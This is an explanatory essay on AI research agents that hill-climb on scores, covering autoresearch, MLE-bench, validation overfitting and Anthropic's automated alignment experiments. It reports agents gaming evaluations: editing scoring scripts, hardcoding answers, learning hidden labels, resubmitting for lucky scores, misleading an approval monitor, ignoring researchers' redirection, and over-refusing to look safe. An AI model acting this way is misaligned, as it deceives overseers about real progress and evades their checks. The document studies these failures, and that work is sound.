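If better scores mean more useful models, programmers who use those models should get more done. In a 2024 paper, Kevin Cui and colleagues found that developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks in randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

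By contrast, in a trial that METR published in July 2025, sixteen experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well took 19 percent longer on tasks where they were free to use AI. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025), by a METR researcher, argues that expert development exposes work that capability measures miss. Both trials used tools that are now far out of date, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect in late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution, because many claims about productivity rely on what programmers report.

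*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. This growth suggests that users find Codex useful, but they could be wrong, as METR's programmers were when they thought they were saving time.

Epoch AI looked instead at finished work by 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. AI judges estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, a contributor finished more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. A year later, the share was 8 percent. No engineer could do that much in a day unaided, so if the estimates are right, AI saved these contributors a lot of time on some days.

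Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something simpler, and a change that would take a person 30 hours isn't necessarily worth 30 hours of an engineer's pay. The contributors were also building the tool they were using, which makes them an unusually favourable case.

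## Research agents that optimise a validation score

The engineers who build Codex still decide what to work on and which changes to keep. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who is now an independent researcher, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that leaves both decisions to an AI agent. It is the simplest form of automated research loop, in which an agent keeps trying to improve one score and can run all night. In the experiments so far, agents that could see only a score have mostly made real gains, even though hundreds of attempts against the same score should worsen adaptive overfitting and the selection of changes that scored well by chance. The serious failures came when agents could see the answers or grade themselves.

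### How autoresearch works

The agent works on a program that trains a small language model on a single graphics chip (GPU). It may edit one file, which contains the model's design and training procedure. A second file, which the agent may not edit, prepares the data and computes the score. A third contains the agent's instructions, written by a person in plain English. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and otherwise reverts to the previous version. It runs about 12 experiments an hour.

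The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode text it hasn't trained on. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. The fixed training time keeps the comparison fair, because a bigger model has to make up for its slower training within the same five minutes. However, the agent finds the best model for one GPU, and results from different hardware can't be compared.

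Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy let the agent work for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, the changes made a larger model train 11 percent faster. The counts come from Karpathy's own post on X. *Leaderboard*, the log of his language-model project nanochat, doesn't include them but confirms that the changes worked on a larger model.

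That leaderboard ranks training recipes by how long eight GPUs take to produce a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combination of 22 tests. Karpathy took the changes the agent had found on a 12-layer model and applied them to a 24-layer one, and the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The changes might not have carried over, because what suits a small model may not suit a large one. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates) he had tuned on 12 layers was half of what worked best for a 26-layer model.

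The scores on the 22 tests are further evidence that the gains were real, since autoresearch judges its experiments only by bits per byte. Five training runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, against 0.257 for seven runs of the previous recipe, even though the new runs used about 8 percent less text. The earlier runs ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, so a single new run would have been weak evidence. But if the new runs vary as much as the old ones, the difference between the averages is nearly four times its standard error.

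The log shows that the 20 changes work as a group, but not that each one helps. A loop that keeps any change with a better score will sometimes keep a useless one that scored better by chance, and nothing in the loop removes it later.

People had set the three previous records on this leaderboard, cutting the time by 4, 5 and 27 percent. The 4 and 5 percent cuts came from adjustments to training, and the agent's 11 percent cut was larger than both. The 27 percent cut came from a different training dataset, which another user of the project had suggested. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent can't change the dataset, because the data are outside the file it may edit.

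Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automatic tuning methods that companies had used for years. He replied that those methods were far weaker, since his agent can write any code and learn from its previous experiments. Because the agent isn't limited to options that people have laid out for it, as an AutoML system is, there is also a new risk that it will write code that cheats.

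### The gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench, the collection of past Kaggle contests, allows a more systematic check because every task has a hidden test set. An agent improves its solution using a validation score, then submits one version, which wins a medal if it would have earned at least bronze on Kaggle. In 2025 Edan Toledo and colleagues tried choosing the final version by its test score instead. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. So the agents had often produced a medal-winning solution but submitted a worse one.

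The figure overstates any overfitting to the validation data. The test score used to pick the version also decides the medal, so no other way of choosing could win more medals. Choosing by test score also favours versions that scored well by luck, as does picking the best of several chatbot versions by their Arena scores. Choosing by validation score doesn't benefit from luck on the test, even if the validation scores are unbiased.

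Hambardzumyan and colleagues also list several reasons the validation scores were unreliable. Agents reported their own scores and could game them. A bug in a solution could inflate its score. Solutions could be scored on different random splits of the data, so a mediocre one could win by drawing an easy split. A longer search makes these problems worse because more solutions get a chance at an undeserved high score.

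Their own agent, AIRA2, uses a stricter procedure. It splits the labeled data once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80 percent of the data, another 10 percent guides the search, and the last 10 percent is used only to choose the final solution. A separate program scores every solution on the same examples, and the agent sees the score but never the labels of those examples.

On 30 of the MLE-bench contests, AIRA2 beat an average of 81.5 percent of the other entrants after 24 hours and 83.1 percent after 72. The best earlier agent beat 72.7 percent. The new scoring explains only part of the improvement, since AIRA2 also runs eight experiments at once and lets its agents debug their code as they go. However, the earlier agents could train on all the labeled data, while AIRA2 set aside a fifth of it.

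After testing the components separately, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the "overfitting" in earlier work. Toledo is one of the paper's lead authors, so this revises his own group's diagnosis. The conclusion fits the results over time. Earlier agents had got worse when they searched for longer, but agents with consistent scoring were still improving slightly between 24 and 72 hours. This is encouraging for anyone building such a loop, because a better scoring program can fix most of the noise, while real overfitting would require fresh data, which may be expensive or impossible to get.

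### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues asked how much an agent's final model can depend on the validation set. They suspected that it depends very little, because a good recipe in machine learning is usually short. An expert who is told the type of network, the learning rate and a few other choices can rebuild the model without seeing the scores that led to it.

The formula for models fixed in advance turns this idea into a guarantee, even though a model that an agent found by hill-climbing isn't fixed in advance. If somebody can rebuild the model from a short message and the training data alone, it is one of the models that messages of that length can describe. The set of these models is fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, so the formula applies, with the number of possible messages as the number of models.

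Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are no more than V^(B+1) messages. For n validation examples and a risk of failure d, the validation score of a rebuilt model can then be off by at most

ε = √( ((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )

Under this formula, called the description-length bound, the validation score can mislead more when the message is longer and less when there are more validation examples. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message, 20,000 examples and a 5 percent risk of failure, the limit is 9.8 percentage points. This guarantee is weak because the formula counts every string of 32 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, while actual recipes use a small set of technical terms. Bertran and colleagues therefore treat message length as a rough measure of how much a model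 depends on the validation set, and they rely mainly on experiments.

In the first experiment, an agent called the explorer ran a loop modeled on autoresearch for up to several hundred rounds and saw each model's validation score. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent read its notes and compressed the recipe into at most 64 tokens, and separately into at most 32. A third agent, with no memory of the search, received only this recipe and the training data, and had to build the model without any tuning. All three agents were copies of Claude Opus. One recipe for CIFAR-10 specified a type of convolutional network, its layer sizes, the learning rate, the batch size, and no augmentation of the training images. Other recipes used dense shorthand, such as "12L" for 12 layers.

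The rebuilt model counted as a success if its validation score was no more than 5 percent worse than the explorer's, in relative terms.

| Task | Validation examples | Records rebuilt from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying artificial gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
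| Language modeling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| Generating images (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

In total, 38 of the 41 records passed, and doubling the recipe to 64 tokens gave the same counts. On all eight tasks, the explorers' scores on a test set that no agent saw stayed close to their validation scores. This second result is more direct evidence on whether hundreds of rounds of hill-climbing lead to overfitting in practice.

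The 5 percent rule is easy to meet on some tasks. Explorers reached about 94 percent accuracy on the film reviews, so anything above roughly 90 percent passed, and agents with a blank recipe averaged 91.1 percent. Passing on this task is therefore almost no evidence that a recipe was useful. The gene-expression data are a better test. Explorers reached about 75 percent there, and agents with a blank recipe averaged 61.8 percent, well below the passing threshold.

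The clearest evidence of how much information matters comes from a language model whose recipe had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Bertran and colleagues shortened the recipe step by step from 64 tokens to 4, and had five fresh agents rebuild the model at each length. Performance stayed steady down to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the recipe no longer had room for the batch size and two design details.

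### Telling the agent only "better" or "not better"

In the second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, not the model's score. This one-bit feedback is a simplified version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

One-bit feedback makes the possible histories easy to count. Suppose the search stops after T models or a set number of records, whichever comes first. The first model always counts as a record, so by the time of the j-th record there are at most

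N = (T − 1)! / ( (j − 1)! · (T − j)! )

ways in which the earlier records could have fallen among the rounds. Each way leads to one model, and the formula for models fixed in advance applies to all N of them. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 models and seven records, which gives about 14 million possible models for the seventh record. That sounds like a lot, but the coin-flip attack on a leaderboard chose from 2^1000. With 5,000 validation examples, the score of the first record can be off by at most 2.4 points and that of the seventh by 4.7, at a total risk of 5 percent.

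A sharper calculation that accounts for the models' accuracy reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The measured differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points. These margins are tight enough to be useful, unlike the 32-token bound. They also apply to the explorer's own models, while the first experiment's guarantee covers only the rebuilt ones.

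On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the held-out data as explorers that saw the full score, or slightly better. There were only three runs of each kind, so the small advantage may be chance. Bertran and colleagues think the agents mostly choose between very different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The full score would presumably be more useful to an agent making very small improvements.

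### Agents with access to the answers

Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit, so that a test for overfitting would have something to detect. They let the explorer open the validation data, including the labels, and told it to maximise the validation score regardless of the consequences. For several tasks, they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels that an agent could memorise. They cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200.

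The agents soon found that training on the validation data worked best. Some mixed it into the training set, and others switched to it entirely for a second phase. For 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the held-out score.

Fresh agents then tried to rebuild these models from recipes of up to 128 tokens, without the validation data. In all 38 cases, they failed to match the validation score, and their models performed about as well as the explorer's did on held-out data. They also failed in six of the 64 records without serious overfitting. A failed reconstruction is thus a fairly good warning sign, at least for overfitting this blatant.

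The control is less informative about subtler cases. A recipe that amounts to "train on the validation data" can't work for an agent that has no validation data, so these failures were nearly guaranteed. Bertran and colleagues say they were not trying to imitate every subtle form of overuse. They also changed the instructions, the access to the data and sometimes the data at once, so we can't tell whether an agent under the same pressure would have cheated if it could see only a score.

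### Why reuse did so little harm to human benchmarks

Human researchers also pass on their results as short recipes. An ImageNet paper may draw on hundreds of experiments, but other groups take from it a design and a handful of settings, then retrain the model themselves. Anything that worked only because of quirks in the validation images would need a long description, so most of it is not passed on.

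The final list of guesses in the coin-flip attack depends on 1,000 choices, because the contestant either kept or reversed each of 1,000 random lists. Recording those choices takes 1,000 bits, but 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 530. A contestant could cheat this way on Kaggle, but nobody could write the attack as a recipe that another person would recognise as machine learning.

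This adds to Mania and colleagues' finding that models resist overfitting because they resemble each other. If most successful models come from a small stock of familiar ingredients, they will tend to make similar mistakes. The agents also found equally good models with one bit of information per attempt, which supports Blum and Hardt's guess that researchers who react only to clear records use very little of the information in a leaderboard. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang had made a similar argument about human researchers in 2021. They proposed measuring overfitting by how long a description of the model would have to be for an expert who knew the field but nothing that came from the test set.

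Claude is not quite that expert, because it has read papers written after years of tuning on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A recipe that names a well-known network may therefore include design choices that the test images had shaped. The held-out data wouldn't reveal this, because Bertran and colleagues made them by splitting the standard test sets in two. They acknowledge that memorised data could bypass both of their restrictions, and suggest repeating the work on datasets collected after the model's training. Their synthetic gene-expression data already avoid much of the problem, and all four of those records passed. For ImageNet, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built is better evidence that years of human tuning had done little damage.

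Short recipes also don't protect against shortcuts. "Look for the metal token in the X-ray" is very short, and it would work just as well on a held-out set from the same hospitals.

### Do the gains hold on hidden tests?

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' validation gains carry over to hidden data across a wider range of tasks. It gave six kinds of research agent 18 machine-learning problems, such as protecting private data or making a model forget part of its training. All six used the language model GPT-5.4 and had 100 attempts per problem. The agents saw only validation scores, and a separate program tested the best solution once on the hidden data.

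On a scale where 100 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores, autoresearch improved the hidden test score by an average of 19.2 points. Its gains on the validation and test sets differed by an average of 3.3 points, ranging from 2.5 to 4.5 across the six agents, so most of the validation gain carried over to the hidden test. Zou and colleagues use absolute differences, so the 3.3 points include cases where the solution did better on the hidden test, and the part due to overfitting must be smaller.

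However, gains on individual problems varied widely around this average. Four of the 18 problems account for about two-thirds of autoresearch's total gain. On five others it gained less than 3.3 points, so an ordinary gap between validation and test scores could be as large as the improvement.

Autoresearch's plain keep-or-revert rule hardly hurt its results. The best of the six agents, which explores a branching tree of ideas in four stages, gained 19.3 points. Autoresearch did best where many small changes helped. It tended to get stuck where most changes failed, because it discards any idea that doesn't improve the score immediately.

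Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested agents on published models from fields such as astronomy, chemistry and ecology. In a pilot study, they gave the agent only each paper and its code and data. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation by reporting results on a favorable part of the test set, changing the scoring script or writing the final answers directly into the code. The researchers note that this can happen without any intent to cheat, since scientific code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed data split.

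The main study used cleaned-up code and kept the test set hidden from the agents. Four agents had 12 hours and eight GPUs for each run, while a separate agent scored the results and another checked for misconduct and found none. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one agent beat the best published result on the hidden test. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by an average of 10.4 percent and Codex by 4.4 percent. The result for all 20 benchmarks is a little flattering because it takes the best of four agents on each one, and three of those best gains were only 1 to 1.5 percent. The averages for individual agents are not affected by this selection.

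Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or making networks deeper. In one of the largest, Claude Opus replaced the published model for detecting cones on the surface of Mars with another well-known detector, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The increase is probably partly due to how little the published model had been tuned, as with the old losses in metric learning.

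The clearest case of an agent pursuing the score itself comes from work on an ordinary product. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) needed a program that could use an error-prone speech-recognition transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited. They gave Claude Code and Codex the same blank file, 258 labelled transcripts and a scoring script, and ran each agent three times. The score was a sum of error rates, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

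Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, so on scores alone Codex's looked ten times better. Both agents had found the same basic method, but Codex had also written answers to individual transcripts into its code. Each of its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. A check like that of Bertran and colleagues would probably have caught the problem, since 41 verse numbers and the rules for using them don't fit into 32 tokens.

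Askarbekuly and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hidden test set. They told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers when a transcript failed, and kept each run from seeing the others. The memorised answers disappeared, but because they made these changes together, nobody can tell which one was responsible. On the hidden transcripts, Codex, which had memorised answers in the first study, was better than Claude at the main task of finding and separating the verses, with an error of 0.085 compared with 0.121, but it failed to reject one recording that wasn't a recitation. The best agent-written program had about a tenth of the error of the one that the developers had built by hand over several months, and it now runs in their application.

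## Automated alignment researchers: two experiments at Anthropic

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, rarely has a score that measures almost exactly what researchers want, as the developers of the Quran program had. Researchers can't measure honesty directly, for example, so they use benchmarks that catch certain kinds of lies. In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic gave such problems to teams of Claude agents. The agents scored far higher than human researchers had, but their methods carried over to new tests more consistently in the experiment where they had to improve several benchmarks at once.

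### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check all their answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of this problem. A weak language model with 0.5 billion parameters, the teacher, takes the place of the human supervisor, and a stronger model with 4 billion parameters is the student. In the main task, the teacher learns to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. It then labels new pairs, with many mistakes, and the student learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to end up much better than its teacher.

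The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

All three quantities are accuracies on test examples. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy were 60 percent, the ceiling 80 percent and the student's accuracy 65 percent, the PGR would be 5/20, or 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The agents had far more working time than two people have in a week, and they could also invent new methods.

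Each agent worked separately but posted its findings to a shared forum. Wen and colleagues gave every agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. When agents had no assigned direction, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and their final score was lower.

Many of the ideas were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, was to train the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, since those labels are more reliable, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, was to keep only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar texts. The researchers call this second idea "alien", but could still follow how it worked.

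### What carried over

The agents could submit answers to the same test set as often as they liked, so it served as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, and the 0.97 is a validation score rather than a proper test result. To see whether the gains were real, the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks: judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are right, and doing the same for computer programs. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

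The best idea worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, and those were much worse for code.

A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers took an idea that had achieved a PGR of 0.78, estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's existing knowledge poorly, since they had asked it only for an A or B with no reasoning first. They may be right, but the trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it can't show what went wrong. The mathematics and code tests had kept the same two small models, so those tests are evidence only of transfer to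 new data.

### Shortcuts that survived a change of data

Wen and colleagues let the agents hill-climb on the chat task because the other two were easy to game. On the math task, agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem is often correct, so they could label solutions by counting. For the coding task, the researchers had collected programs from several language models so that a single model's style wouldn't bias the labels. The agents identified which programs came from the same model and which models were right more often. They also wrote their own tests and ran the programs.

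The experiment tested what a student can learn from a weak supervisor, and these methods ignore the supervisor. Any of them might still satisfy someone who only wanted correct labels.

The researchers had prepared an out-of-distribution test, using data that deliberately differed from the original, but the shortcuts passed it. The differences were probably not the kind that would expose the shortcuts. The new mathematics problems came from another competition, AIME, where the most frequent answer will often still be right. The new programming problems were harder, but a model that writes better programs for easy problems probably writes better ones for hard problems too.

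A challenge set of problems whose most frequent answer is wrong could have exposed the counting trick, but none of the researchers had predicted what the agents would find. The researchers recommend hill-climbing on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones.

Agents also exploited luck by varying the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. In the extreme case, an agent trained one method with many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully. Some agents misused the scoring service to learn hidden labels.

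Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the harm from picking winners by a flawed score an "overfitting tax" and advises repairing the scoring before crediting a system with better ideas. Such overfitting can't explain the whole result on the chat task, though, because two ideas discovered there also worked on mathematics.

### Ten failures and a score that punishes neglect

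*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment with much stricter scoring. The paper also exists under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours.

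An agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before getting any results. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper and uses neither benchmark data nor help from a stronger model. A model is then trained with the method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it. The agents can see the benchmarks' names but not the test questions.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks for the agents to climb on. For each one, the scoring program computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

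c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for k benchmarks is (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ)^(1/k).

Suppose a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third. Its ordinary average is about 60 percent, but its geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/3), or about 20 percent. A second method that closes 50 percent on all three scores 50 percent by either measure. An agent optimizing the ordinary average would keep the first method, while one optimizing the geometric mean would keep the second. Going from 1 to 2 percent on one benchmark raises the geometric mean by the same proportion as going from 45 to 90 percent on another, since both double one factor in the product. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero.

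The table gives the geometric mean for the best method on each failure, from Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | Says things it has indicated are false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79 |
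| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 |
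| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

### Hidden benchmarks, larger models and audits

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. In all ten cases, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some of these hidden tests closely resembled the visible ones. The power-seeking test used new games from a collection the agents had already optimized against. The prompt injection test was more demanding because it had the model operate software tools, which the visible benchmarks had not.

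For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best hidden score and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains held in the larger models, several of which came from a different developer. For example, the method for power seeking, discovered on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, still worked on a Phi model with 14 billion.

They also ran open-ended audits with a tool called Petri. In each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a situation meant to provoke the failure, talks to the model for up to five turns, and then rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Nobody had used the audits to choose methods, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

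For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard as well as the winner.

| Method | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner was no better than a mid-ranked method. The agents may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. There could also be a slow gain near the top that the audits, with four methods per failure, were too noisy to detect. Under any of these explanations, leaderboard rank is not a reliable way to tell which of two methods in the upper half is safer.

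### Twenty-eight researchers who could not try again

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The researchers don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people wrote down a method and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try roughly 150 methods per failure and keep the best. Some of the agents' lead must be luck. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each. If a failure has four benchmarks and the untrained model starts at 50 percent, the best of 150 equally good methods would score very roughly 9 points too high. That is small compared with the agents' lead on jailbreaks, where they closed 67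 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 10 percent. On sycophancy, the agents closed 26 percent and the best human idea 12 percent, so luck could explain much of the difference.

On jailbreaks, five agents needed 14.5 hours of trial and error to beat an idea that a person had written down without running any experiments. The agents' advantage seems to be that they can run repeated trials cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the researchers were paid. Still, the agents did not need human ideas as a starting point. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 further runs that each started from a human idea.

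### Cheating and losses that passed the check

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approves methods (some cases fit more than one category). Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became the method reported for a failure. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only cheating that other Claude models detected.

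The damage to other abilities is a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, arithmetic or IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Yet all ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because a method fails the check only if its 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 prompts, each interval is about plus or minus 6 points, so a method fails only if the score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

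A single drop of 10 points could be partly noise, but if the methods had done no harm and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. The results are not fully independent, because some failures share a model and all of them share the same prompts, but real harm is still a better explanation than noise. Testing on a larger set of prompts would have detected the harm.

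In another set of runs, which had a stricter check for side effects, twelve agents spent a week trying to correct ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, scored by the Petri audit. The highest-scoring version closed 48 percent of the gap, but the researchers rejected it because it had started refusing harmless requests. Every other version that scored above 21.6 percent failed the same check, so the final winner closed 21.6 percent. Refusing more requests was the easiest way to look safe, and without the check, a version that did this would have topped the agents' leaderboard.

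In an experiment closer to self-improvement, Chen and colleagues also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the agents closed 65 percent of the gap on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agents were optimizing for the audit score, and the audit covers just ten failures, whereas Anthropic's training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do.

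### Climbing on one benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave some teams only one. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9 percent of the gap on its single benchmark. The same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one benchmark the team had never seen, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9 percent.

The researchers conclude that the method had learned superficial features of one benchmark. But their chart shows that it also closed 69.4 percent of the gap on the hidden test with software tools, a result they omit from their discussion. The method, which was optimized on one benchmark, transferred very well to that new test but not at all to two others.

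A larger trial on jailbreaks gives firmer evidence. Three teams of eight agents each worked to raise scores on a different benchmark, and every team made good progress on its own benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three measures it had not seen. Two measured resistance to attacks, and the third measured how often the model still answers harmless requests. For all three winners, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that refused more requests of every kind could gain on resistance to attacks and lose on harmless requests. But two of the three measures fell for each winner, so at least one measure of resistance to attacks got worse every time.

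Teams that optimized for several jailbreak benchmarks with the same small model found methods that did transfer. This is fairly direct evidence that using a variety of benchmarks helps. It doesn't show that the geometric mean is essential, because no team optimized for the ordinary average of several benchmarks.

### Why the second design transferred better

The number of benchmarks is the only difference between the two experiments that anyone has tested separately, and it probably explains part of the better transfer. A trick like counting the most frequent answer works on one kind of data, so it would be useless to an agent that also had to improve on two benchmarks built in other ways.

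The form of the submission could also matter. In the weak-teacher experiment, the agents submitted predictions for unlabeled test examples that they could see, so they could look for patterns such as which model had written a program. In the later experiment, they submitted a trained model, and the test questions stayed hidden. This rules out some shortcuts completely but doesn't reduce the role of luck, and resubmitting the same model was still the most common form of cheating.

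The agents in the later experiment were also newer, and their problems may have been easier. Other researchers had already published remedies for most of the ten failures. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed the same published approach. Training a strong model on a weak model's labels is a more open problem, and a method for it may depend more on the particular pair of models.

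The two experiments also used different standards for success. Chen and colleagues counted a method as transferring if it beat a model with no corrective training. Wen and colleagues compared the transferred ideas with the best methods that people had tuned. Their one failure on a new model came at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was 0.5 points. The largest model in Chen and colleagues' transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, and several of their ten methods might have gained no more than 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.

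### What agents do when the score is mostly noise

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has studied the logs of similar runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions, which a leaderboard ranked by a hidden measure. The team sometimes copied an agent's conversation mid-run and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Agents may lie in response to this question, but many answered frankly.

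In one run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The questioning revealed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising the hidden one directly. A third had decided that the hidden measure was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions to try to get a lucky score. None of this spoiled the overall result, so the researcher had missed it.

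The same habit dominated a run with no objective measure. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing for a given claim, and a language model graded each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The team told them to go back to doing research, but they gave priority to their original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with another Claude model had the same result. One agent restarted with an empty memory and began to collect new data, but it went back to chasing the score after losing first place on the leaderboard. The team suspects that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

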